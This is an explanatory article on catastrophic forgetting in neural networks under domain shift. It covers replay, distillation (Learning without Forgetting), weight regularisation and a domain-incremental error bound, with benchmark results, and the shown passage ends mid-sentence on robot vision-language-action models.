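# Catastrophic forgetting under domain shift: why preserving each task's input-output mapping is not enough

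## Continual learning, forgetting and changes in the input

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sources without full access to the earlier data. Usually, a developer instead collects a dataset, shuffles it, trains a neural network on all of it and stops. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers that turn each input into an output. If training resumes later on new material alone, the network usually loses much of its earlier ability, sometimes within a few steps. Catastrophic forgetting is this sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

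Companies can avoid catastrophic forgetting by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how practitioners tend to do this despite the computation it requires. They can't do so when the old data is too bulky to keep or privacy rules forbid keeping it.

### Why new learning overwrites old

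The name goes back to an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989, which French (1999) recounts in detail in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right.

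In an older experiment, human volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. The contrast between this and forgetting in neural networks led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic".

Networks forget because all tasks share the same parameters. At each training step, an algorithm works out which small change to every parameter would reduce the error on the current examples, and makes that change. When those examples come only from the new task, the calculation ignores the old task, and the parameters move away from the values that suited it. These many small changes harm performance on earlier tasks, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who foresaw the interference, guessed in 1986 that its effects would mostly cancel out.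 French uses the term "weight cliffs" for places where a small change in the parameters ruins what the network could do before. Using separate parameters for everything would prevent forgetting, but sharing them is also what lets a network generalise to inputs it has never met.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that the same network learns both tasks when they are mixed together, so in simple cases forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. This is why continual learning methods are usually compared with joint training, which uses the data of all tasks at once.

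A model with fixed parameters would not forget, but it could not learn new tasks either, so every remedy for forgetting has to balance remembering old tasks against learning new ones. This is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "intransigence" for the opposite failure to forgetting, an inability to learn new tasks, and measured it as a jointly trained reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus the sequentially trained model's accuracy on the same task.

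Researchers still disagree about how strict the trade-off is. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) in effect updated the 1989 experiment by training a small language model on addition, then on reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the model first generated its own examples of the earlier tasks, and the researchers mixed these into the later training, the forgetting disappeared. The same approach nearly removed forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model that went from general web text to mathematics. It failed in a much smaller model that had trained on 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per parameter and had almost no capacity left. That model got worse at English as it improved at Spanish. These results suggest that the trade-off depends on how much spare capacity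 the model has and on whether its training objective includes anything about the old data.

### What can change from one stage to the next

The data in two training stages can differ in several ways, and whether the model should keep its old answers depends on the kind of difference.

Suppose a phone app has learned to identify dog breeds from daylight photographs and now receives pictures taken at night. The lighting has changed, but the app should still label a poodle as a poodle. This is domain shift, a change in the kind of input while the correct answer to each input stays the same. A domain here is a source or style of input, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scanner. Under domain shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of answers given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift, as does Adel (2025) in *The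 Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*.

Concept change is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, the correct answer to "What does it cost to post a letter?" changes when the price goes up.

New classes extend the list of possible answers. A model that can tell cats from dogs may next have to learn cows and horses. Its old answers remain correct, but it must now also tell cats from cows, which never appeared in the same training stage. In Adel's example, a network learns to separate handwritten 1s from 2s, and later 7s from 8s. The hard part is separating 1s from 7s, which look alike and never appeared in the same stage.

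Under domain shift, a model that keeps its old answers is still correct on the old inputs, but how it behaves on the new kind of input remains an open question. If the concept changes instead, the old answers become wrong, and a model that preserves them better will be wrong more consistently.

### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sorted the field's problems by another criterion, namely what information the model has at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, later made the definitions exact. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for an answer, and $c$ for the context, the task or domain that the input comes from.

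In task-incremental learning, the model receives the context $c$ along with the input $x$, so it has to learn a function from $(x, c)$ to $y$. An example is learning the piano and then the violin, since a player always knows which instrument they are playing. A developer could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task, so the main difficulty is sharing useful knowledge between tasks.

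In domain-incremental learning, such as learning to drive in sunshine and then in rain, the model receives only $x$ and must produce $y$. It does not need to identify the context because the possible answers are the same in every context.

In class-incremental learning the model again receives only $x$, but must in effect produce both $c$ and $y$, because each stage brings different classes.

The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits can illustrate all three scenarios. A common exercise splits the digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), which the network learns one after another. In the task-incremental version, the network is told which pair a digit comes from and must say which of the two it is. In the domain-incremental version, it must say whether the digit is even or odd without being told the pair. In the class-incremental version, it must say which of the ten digits it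 is.

Concept change does not fit naturally into the scheme. If the correct $y$ for the same $x$ has changed since last year, no single function from $x$ to $y$ fits both years. The model would have to take the date as part of its input or drop the old answer.

### Four families of remedy

Surveys classify the methods slightly differently. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, group distillation with weight regularisation and add a category for methods that alter the update step. To understand the effect of changing inputs, it is more useful to classify methods by what they hold fixed and on which inputs.

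Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. This trains the model to keep giving the correct answers on those examples, but everything else about the model can change. Some versions store no examples and instead train a second model to generate substitutes for the old data.

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of an earlier model, often its own previous version. It holds the input-output mapping fixed at chosen inputs, called anchor points, whatever happens inside the model. Anchor points may be stored examples from old tasks, generated examples, or the new task's own inputs. Anchoring on the new task's inputs does not generally guarantee that the old tasks are protected.

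Weight regularisation keeps parameters near their old values by penalising changes, with larger penalties for parameters estimated to be more important for earlier tasks. It uses old inputs to estimate importance before the new training begins, but not during that training.

Parameter isolation gives each task or domain its own parameters and freezes the rest. If later training can't change anything a frozen part uses, that part's mapping stays the same on every input, including unfamiliar ones. However, the system must choose the right part at test time, and domain-incremental learning provides no label to identify it.

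Weight regularisation is closer to distillation than it looks. Chaudhry and colleagues derive the penalty from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here applied to the model's output distributions before and after a small change $\Delta\theta$ in its parameters. The divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2,$$

where $F_i$, the importance of parameter $i$, is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to that parameter, taken over the old task's data. Penalising this sum therefore amounts to asking the outputs on the old data to stay put, as far as a local approximation can manage it. Replay, distillation and weight regularisation all tie the model to its behaviour on some definite set of inputs. Only isolation covers inputs outside that set, and it does so by preserving whatever the model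 did there, good or bad.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias compared these families on the five digit pairs under all three scenarios. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the pairs and over 20 runs.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Weight regularisation (elastic weight consolidation) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
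| Distillation on the new task's inputs | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate network per task | 99.6 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

When the network is given the task's identity, nearly every method works. Without it, weight regularisation barely improves on doing nothing. It scores 63% on a two-way choice, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 20% on ten digits, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the last pair it had learned. Replay performs best of the remedies.

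The order was the same on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in a hundred classes, which the researchers split into ten groups of ten. In the domain-incremental version, final accuracy was 18% for plain training, 22% for weight regularisation, 29% for distillation, 39% for replay and 47% for joint training. The networks were small and the domains were artificial, since a 0 and a 2 share the label "even" only because the researchers assigned it to both. The researchers consider such splits less realistic for the domain-incremental case, which they think may be the least studied of the three.

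### How forgetting is measured

The standard measure comes from Chaudhry and colleagues. After each training stage the experimenter tests the model on every task so far. Let $a_{l,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $l$. The forgetting of task $j$ after stage $k$ is the best accuracy the model had on it at any earlier stage, minus its accuracy now:

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}.$$

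Average forgetting is the mean of this over all tasks except the newest, which the model has had no chance to forget. The same formula appears in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), so the measure is in current use. With invented scores for three tasks, in per cent:

| Test set | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
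| Task 1 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Task 2 | – | 88 | 80 | 88 − 80 = 8 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 85 | – |

Average forgetting is (30 + 8) / 2 = 19 points. Average accuracy after the last stage is (60 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 75%. Papers report both because average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model failed to learn a new task or forgot an old one. A model with 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one has the same average accuracy as a model with the reverse scores.

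Backward transfer is a similar measure, but it compares a task's current score with its score right after its own training stage instead of its best past score. In the table, the two measures differ only in sign, and backward transfer is −19. They also differ in size when a task improves for a while before it declines. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task that scores 70, 80, 60 and 50 over four stages. It loses 30 points by their measure (80 to 50) and 20 by backward transfer (70 to 50).

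Neither number is enough to determine how much a network has retained. French describes early work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn old material. Some networks that failed every old item relearned them very quickly, so the knowledge had been hard to access but not erased. A score of zero can therefore understate what a network has retained, though later studies found that networks sometimes lose more of the old knowledge than these results suggest.

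A high score can overstate how well a model has retained a task. Every accuracy in such a table comes from the task's held-out test set, which the experimenter set aside from the same collection as the training data. The model has not seen those exact inputs, but it has seen thousands like them. The table therefore records in-domain accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs like those a task was trained on. If task 1 was naming animals in photographs, the 60 in the last column is the model's accuracy on more photographs. The table does not include out-of-domain accuracy, which is accuracy on altered or new kinds of input for the same task, such as sketches of the same animals. Two models with identical tables could differ widely in out-of-domain accuracy.

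What, then, does a good score in this table guarantee once the inputs change?

Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on prior data. They argue that if those outputs stay the same, performance should also stay the same on any task that overlaps with that data. The argument is sound where the task and the data overlap. Outside the overlap, agreement between the old and new models on the prior data does not strictly limit how much they differ. Networks do generalise, so preserving the mapping at enough points may well preserve it at nearby points too, but this has to be tested by experiment. A robot, for example, can keep its skill in the scenes it trained on and lose it in altered ones.

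Catastrophic forgetting matters most for models that developers keep updating after release, and there are now many of these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes retraining a programming model on its users' reactions and shipping a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against fixed evaluation suites for any significant loss. Jiang and colleagues survey language models for security, health care, finance and law that are repeatedly updated. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studies maintenance models at Bosch that must cover 25 product configurations introduced over five years, with the older configurations still in operation.

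In the US, manufacturers of medical devices can have planned changes to their AI software reviewed in advance. Under the Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes how it will modify the software and validate each change. The agency reviews this plan once, with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each (Federal Register, 2024).

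## Keeping old answers on new images: Learning without Forgetting

Distillation on the new task's own inputs scored 71% on the domain-incremental digit pairs, against 60% for plain training. It is best known from Learning without Forgetting, a method that Li and Hoiem (2016) developed to add abilities to an image classifier whose original training data was no longer available. For example, a robot that can recognise a standard list of objects might have to learn the particular objects in someone's house.

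Learning without Forgetting uses each new image's label to train the network on the new task, and uses the old network's output on the same image in place of the missing old data.

### The procedure and the loss

The network has three groups of parameters. The shared parameters $\theta_s$ turn an image into a representation. An output layer with parameters $\theta_o$ turns that representation into answers for the old task, and a second output layer, with parameters $\theta_n$, does the same for the new task. This is task-incremental learning, because the user knows which task an image belongs to and reads the matching output layer.

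Training has four steps:

1. Run every new image through the old network and record the probabilities $y_o$ that it gives to the old classes. A network that can name 1,000 kinds of object gives some probability to each of them even for a photograph of a church interior.
2. Add output nodes for the new classes, with random weights.
3. Freeze $\theta_s$ and $\theta_o$, and train only $\theta_n$ until it stops improving. Li and Hoiem call this the warm-up.
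4. Unfreeze everything and train all three groups on the new images.

In the last step, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{old} + \mathcal{R}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{new}$ is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct new label. $\mathcal{R}$ is weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights that pulls them all towards zero. $\mathcal{L}_{old}$ is the distillation loss, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one:

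$$\mathcal{L}_{old} = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} y_o'^{(i)} \log \hat{y}_o'^{(i)}, \qquad y_o'^{(i)} = \frac{(y_o^{(i)})^{1/T}}{\sum_j (y_o^{(j)})^{1/T}}.$$

Here $l$ is the number of old classes, $y_o$ holds the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}_o$ the current ones, and the second formula applies to both. The loss is smallest when the current probabilities equal the recorded ones. The constant $T$, which Li and Hoiem set to 2, raises the small probabilities relative to the large ones. If the old network gave three classes 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula turns these into about 70%, 22% and 7%. The new network then also has to reproduce the small probabilities, which help show which classes the old network treats as similar.

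The weight $\lambda_o$ was 1 in most of the experiments, and a larger value favours the old task over the new one. Three other ways of measuring the distance between old and new outputs worked almost as well. Penalising changes to the shared weights themselves worked less well. Li and Hoiem suspect this is because many small changes to weights can add up to a large change in the output.

### How much the old task lost

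Most of the experiments used AlexNet, an image network that was a few years old in 2016 and classified about 57% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The old task was to recognize either ImageNet's 1,000 categories of object or Places365's 365 kinds of scene, and both datasets have more than a million training images. The new tasks had between 5,000 and 6,000 training images each, except for the MNIST handwritten digits, which Li and Hoiem included because they expected their method to do badly there.

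The table shows how many percentage points of old-task accuracy each method lost compared with the original network. "Plain fine-tuning" means training on the new task without a distillation loss.

| Old task | New task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Places365 scenes | Indoor scenes | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
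| Places365 scenes | Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet objects | Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet objects | Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 scenes | Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet objects | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

When the new images resembled the old ones, performance on the old task fell by about one point. PASCAL VOC's categories, for example, are broader versions of ImageNet's, and the indoor scenes are close to those in Places365. The loss was larger when the new images were close-up photographs of birds, particularly if the old task was recognising scenes, and largest when they were digits.

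Joint training, which mixed real ImageNet images with the digits, lost only 0.1 points on ImageNet, so one network could easily hold both tasks. Learning without Forgetting lost 7.3 points because it had to preserve ImageNet performance using pictures of digits. On the photographic tasks, it prevented between a half and three quarters of the loss from plain fine-tuning, but on the digits little more than a quarter.

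The method usually matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the new task too, which surprised Li and Hoiem. They think holding the old outputs steady keeps the network from overfitting the small new dataset.

Other results in the paper make the method look less reliable. With VGG, a larger network, adding the bird species task lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.2 for joint training. When Li and Hoiem added several tasks one after another, performance on the old task fell further behind joint training. Before each new task, they had to record the network's answers for the older tasks again, so the recorded answers came from a network that had already drifted. They also describe a nearly identical method, developed independently, whose inventors concluded that keeping the original data was necessary. Those inventors tested their method by moving from a small dataset to a large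 one, and Li and Hoiem believe this explains most of the disagreement.

The old-task figures here are all in-domain accuracies, measured on ordinary ImageNet or Places365 images, so the drops occurred on the kind of input the old network was trained on. Li and Hoiem anticipated this problem, noting that identical outputs on all relevant images would guarantee identical accuracy, but that the new images may not represent the old ones well.

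The problem also affects a method that came out at almost the same time. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed new environments, such as a different sensor or different lighting, and also used no old data. Li and Hoiem describe the method as freezing the old output layer and discouraging changes in the shared representation. In their seven AlexNet comparisons, it learned the new task slightly worse than Learning without Forgetting every time and protected the old task better only twice. After training on the digits, it lost 10.2 points on ImageNet, as much as plain fine-tuning.

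### Why matching outputs on new inputs can fail

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training on the old task has left it with weights (1, 0). Old inputs look like (1, 0) and new inputs look like (1, 1), so the model outputs 1 on both.

Distillation on the new inputs records that output of 1 and penalises departures from it. The output on the input (1, 1) is $w_1 + w_2$, so the penalty is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy this, but so do (0.5, 0.5) and (−3, 4). The output on the old input is just $w_1$, which the penalty does not constrain.

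Weight decay then moves the model towards (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest norm of all pairs that sum to 1, about 0.71 compared with 1 for (1, 0). The distillation penalty is computed only on the input (1, 1), so it always changes both weights by the same amount and cannot affect the difference between them. Weight decay shrinks that difference a little at every step, so the weights move from (1, 0) towards (0.5, 0.5) while the penalty stays close to zero. By the end, the model outputs 0.5 on the old input, and no measurement on the new data has revealed the change.

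A more varied set of new inputs would have prevented this. Suppose the new data also contained (1, 0.5). The old model outputs 1 there too, so the weights would have to satisfy both $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$, and only (1, 0) does. The new inputs need to vary in the ways that the old answers depend on, but they don't need to look like the old inputs.

This plausibly explains the pattern in the 2016 results. Photographs of birds contain textures, edges, shadows and backgrounds, so matching the old outputs on thousands of them constrains most of what an ImageNet classifier uses. White digits on a black background exercise far less of the network.

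### A bound on the old task's error

Li and Hoiem ended their paper by proposing, as future work, a bound on how badly a network can perform on the old task when its outputs match the original network's on a sample from a different distribution. *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (Shi and Wang, 2023) gives a bound of this kind for domain-incremental learning. Its analysis covers binary classification.

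Call the old model $H$ and the new model $h$. Write $\varepsilon_{old}(h)$ for the share of old-domain inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_{new}(h, H)$ for the share of new-domain inputs on which the two models give different answers. Then

$$\varepsilon_{old}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{new}(h, H) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_{old}, D_{new}) \;+\; \varepsilon_{old}(H).$$

The proof takes two steps. If the new model gets an old input wrong, then either it disagrees with the old model on that input or the old model was wrong too. Hence

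$$\varepsilon_{old}(h) \le \varepsilon_{old}(h, H) + \varepsilon_{old}(H).$$

The disagreement in this formula is on old inputs, which are no longer available. The second step replaces it with disagreement on new inputs and adds an allowance for the difference between the two. The allowance is half the divergence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_{old}, D_{new}) = \sup_{h_1, h_2} \Big|\Pr_{x \sim D_{old}}[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim D_{new}}[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)]\Big|.$$

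Two models of the type in use may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. Half the divergence is the largest difference in disagreement rate between the domains for any such pair. It is 0 when the domains are identical, and 1 when some pair disagrees on every input in one domain and on none in the other.

Of the three terms, distillation reduces only the disagreement on new data. The divergence depends on the two domains and on how flexible the models are, so stronger distillation does not change it. The old model's error is fixed before the new training begins, and preserving the model's outputs preserves that error too. If, for illustration, the disagreement were 2%, half the divergence were 30% and the old model's error were 5%, the new model could get up to 37% of old inputs wrong. Perfect distillation would only lower this limit to 35%.

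The two-weight model reaches the worst case the bound permits. Suppose it answers "yes" when its output exceeds 0.75, and "yes" is correct for the old input. The old weights (1, 0) give "yes" on both kinds of input, while the new weights (0.5, 0.5) give "yes" only on the new one. The new model therefore agrees with the old model on all new data but gets every old input wrong, even though the old model makes no errors. Half the divergence is 1 because the two models disagree on all old inputs and no new ones, so the bound permits an error of 100%.

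### Replay in the same bound

Replay stores some old examples, so it offers other ways to estimate the error on the old domain. Shi and Wang combine three estimates, with weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that add up to 1:

$$\varepsilon_{old}(h) \le \gamma\,\varepsilon_{old}(h) + \alpha\big[\varepsilon_{old}(h,H) + \varepsilon_{old}(H)\big] + \beta\big[\varepsilon_{new}(h,H) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \varepsilon_{old}(H)\big].$$

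The $\gamma$ term measures the new model's errors on stored old examples against their correct answers, and the $\alpha$ term measures its disagreement with the old model on those same examples. The $\beta$ term is the bound from the previous formula, which needs only new data.

Existing methods correspond to fixed choices of the weights. Learning without Forgetting puts all the weight on $\beta$, and ordinary replay puts it all on $\gamma$. DER++, a form of replay that stores the old model's outputs with each example, splits the weight evenly between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The divergence appears only in the $\beta$ part, so neither kind of replay has to account for it.

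With replay, the problem is instead that a few hundred stored examples may not represent the whole old domain. The full bound includes a term for this that grows as the memory shrinks and as the models become more flexible. For a high-capacity network with a memory of 400 images, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Shi and Wang also built a method, UDIL, which adjusts the three weights during training and pulls the representations of different domains closer together. They compared it with the others on two sequences with very different kinds of shift. The first has MNIST digits in 20 domains, each rotated up to nine degrees further than the last. The second, CORe50, has images of 50 household objects from 11 domains. The replay methods could store 400 digits or 500 CORe50 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last domain, averaged over all domains.

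| Method | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Rotated digits | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | – | – | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 54.7 | 31.7 |
| Replay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 76.8 | 66.6 |
| DER++ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| UDIL | adjusted | adjusted | adjusted | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| Joint training | – | – | – | 97.2 | 99.1 |

Distillation on new inputs gained seven points over plain fine-tuning on the rotated digits, where each domain resembles the one before, but gained nothing on CORe50. Both forms of replay did far better on both sequences while storing a tiny fraction of the old data. These comparisons leave out methods that start from a large pretrained network, which can make CORe50 much easier.

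The methods match the formula only approximately. Ordinary replay corresponds to $\gamma = 1$ only if every training batch contains as many examples from each old domain as from the new one. Shi and Wang acknowledge that this rarely holds throughout training. The bound also counts wrong answers, whereas the methods minimise smoother losses.

### What the bound leaves open

When the divergence is large, the upper bound gives no protection, but the old task may still be fine. In the 2016 experiments, a network that learned bird species lost 2.3 points on ImageNet, although bird close-ups are easy to tell apart from ImageNet's mixture of objects. The divergence is calculated from the worst pair of models, and ordinary training usually finds a much better pair. For flexible networks, the divergence could be close to its maximum both when distillation works well and when it fails, so it would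 not distinguish the two cases.

A tighter bound also doesn't guarantee a better method. Shi and Wang prove that adjusting the weights always gives a bound at least as tight as any fixed weights. But on a third sequence, of digits with their pixels shuffled differently in each domain, DER++ was slightly more accurate than UDIL, at 93.0% against 92.7%.

The bound also covers only the old domain. If the old task was naming objects in daylight photographs, the bound limits the error on daylight photographs. Bounding the error on the same objects at night would require a second divergence term, between the night images and the images on which training held the model's outputs fixed. Replay removes the first divergence for the inputs it stores, but it doesn't remove the second.

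### Preserving distances between representations

More recent methods without replay try to preserve the network's internal representation as well as its outputs. In *Learning with Preserving for Continual Multitask Learning*, Wang, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn new questions about the same kind of input. For example, a car's camera system might learn to detect traffic signs, then pedestrians, then trucks. The researchers argue that preserving outputs protects only the questions already learned, while the representation also contains information that later questions could use.

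Their method keeps the distillation loss and adds a second penalty. Take a batch of $N$ new inputs, and let $z_i$ be the old network's representation of input $i$ and $z'_i$ the current one. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\big(d(z_i, z_j) - d(z'_i, z'_j)\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two representations. The factor $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the two inputs have the same label in the new task and 0 otherwise. Without this factor, the penalty would resist the training that pushes different classes apart.

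If the distances between all points stay the same, the new representation is a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the old one, so any classifier that worked on the old representation has an equivalent on the new one. An existing output layer would still fail after a rotation because it was trained on the old orientation, so there is good reason to keep the distillation loss. The mask weakens the guarantee because the penalty no longer fixes distances between different classes.

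The clearest gain was on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model learned ten yes-or-no questions in turn, such as whether the person is smiling, with 20,000 images for each. Accuracy on the first question fell from 81% to 46% under Learning without Forgetting, and from 83% to 82% under the new method. Final average accuracy was 64.6% for Learning without Forgetting, 70.1% for plain fine-tuning, 72.2% for a separate network per question and 73.5% for the new method. In a longer version of the paper, Wang, Bae and colleagues (2025) report 76.5% for training on all ten questions at once.

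All the photographs came from the same collection, so domain shift cannot explain why Learning without Forgetting did so badly here. The divergence should be close to zero, and by Shi and Wang's inequality any drop in accuracy then comes from disagreement with the old model. Accuracy on the first question fell by 17 points during the second stage alone, so the distillation loss did not keep the outputs steady, and the new network must have disagreed with the old one on at least about 17% of unseen faces. This weak baseline may exaggerate the new method's advantage, though the method also beat nine other approaches, seven of which stored old examples.

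The gains shrank when the inputs did change. Wang and colleagues used BDD100K, a set of driving images, and varied the weather, type of scene or time of day across the three detection tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Change between tasks | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Learning with Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 75.3 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
| Scene | 73.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
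| Time of day | 76.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| All combined | 76.0 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

The new method led by about a point or less when one condition changed, with standard deviations of four to five points. In Wang and colleagues' own figures, it came last of the three when all the conditions changed together, although they write that it keeps a larger advantage under compounding shifts. Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as the other methods, so there was also little forgetting to prevent on these tasks.

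The distance penalty uses only new inputs, so it shares the weakness of Learning without Forgetting. In the two-weight example, every new input is (1, 1). The distances between identical inputs are zero whatever the weights are, so the penalty would add no constraint.

### Measuring which representations have drifted

Another recent method takes its anchor points from the old domains instead, without storing any images. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026) freezes DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and trains only a small encoder and a small predictor on top of it.

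For every class in every domain, the system stores two averages of DINOv2's features. One gives most weight to the parts of the image that DINOv2 emphasises, which usually contain the object. The other, the context summary, gives most weight to the rest of the image and tends to reflect background and style. During training, the predictor learns to infer the object's representation from the context.

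Before each new domain, the system computes a reference representation for each class and holds it fixed as an anchor. While the new domain trains, the system regularly runs the old context summaries through the current encoder and predictor. If the result for class $c$ from domain $s$ is $r_{s,c}$ and the anchor is $a_c$, the drift is

$$\delta_{s,c} = 1 - \cos(r_{s,c}, a_c),$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A consolidation loss penalises the drift, and it puts extra weight on the classes and domains that have drifted most. The system also classifies images by comparing them with an average representation for each class, and it gives domains with high drift less influence on that average.

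The largest test was DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. Removing the consolidation loss from the full method raised average forgetting from 4.1 to 14.5 points, lowered final accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, and raised average drift at the end from 0.42 to 0.73. Considerable drift remained even with the full method, where forgetting was low, so drift is an imperfect proxy for forgetting.

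Kong and colleagues also tested whether concentrating on the most-drifted classes helps. At their chosen setting, treating all classes alike doubled forgetting to 8.6 points and lowered accuracy to 58.3%. Part of the accuracy drop comes from that setting, because equal treatment with a weaker consolidation loss reached 61.5%, almost the same as the full method, though forgetting was still 9.9 points. Concentrating on the most-drifted classes mainly reduces forgetting and barely changes the best accuracy that tuning can reach.

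On the other benchmarks, the method's final accuracy was 99.7% on CORe50, 87.8% on Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object in four styles) and 79.4% on CDDB-Hard, where the model must recognise fake images from five sources. It was the most accurate of the nine methods compared on CORe50 and Office-Home. It used only 3 GB of graphics memory during training and stored only 14 MB of summaries after all six DomainNet domains.

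DUCT, a competing method that adapts the pretrained network instead of freezing it, was more accurate on DomainNet, at 66.4%. But it used nearly five times as much memory there and lost 39 points to forgetting on CDDB-Hard. The drift-based method had to be tuned separately for each benchmark, and the weight on its consolidation loss ranged from 3 on CORe50 to 300 on DomainNet. Freezing DINOv2 also prevents most forgetting from the start, because the features of an old image can't change and only the small layers on top can drift. Kong and colleagues tested each domain on held-out images in styles the model had trained on, so their results don't include accuracy on unseen styles.

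## A robot that remembers its training scenes but not altered ones

Robotics researchers can measure how well a robot performs a learned task in unfamiliar conditions using two matched benchmarks, which cover the robot's training scenes and altered versions of them.

The robots in these tests run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Pi0, one of the best known, has about three billion parameters. It joins a vision encoder and a language model to an "action expert", a smaller network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of arm movements.

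### Pretrained models barely forget if they have some replay

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built a simulated benchmark for robots that learn one task after another. People demonstrated each task 50 times by steering the simulated arm. Most experiments use four suites of ten tasks:

- In Spatial, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl to pick up is in a different place in each task.
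- In Object, it puts a different grocery item in a basket each time.
- In Goal, the objects stay where they are and the robot must do something different with them.
- LIBERO-10 has longer tasks in different scenes, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained five models on each suite, one task at a time. Two were large pretrained models, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. The other three had 15 to 26 million parameters and little or no pretraining. For replay, the researchers kept 1,000 frames from each finished task, 15–20% of its data, and drew half of every training batch from the stored frames. Each frame contains the camera images and the human's action at one moment of a demonstration.

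They measured forgetting by negative backward transfer. If $a_{l,k}$ is the success rate on task $k$ after training stage $l$, and there are $K$ tasks, the forgetting of task $k$ is

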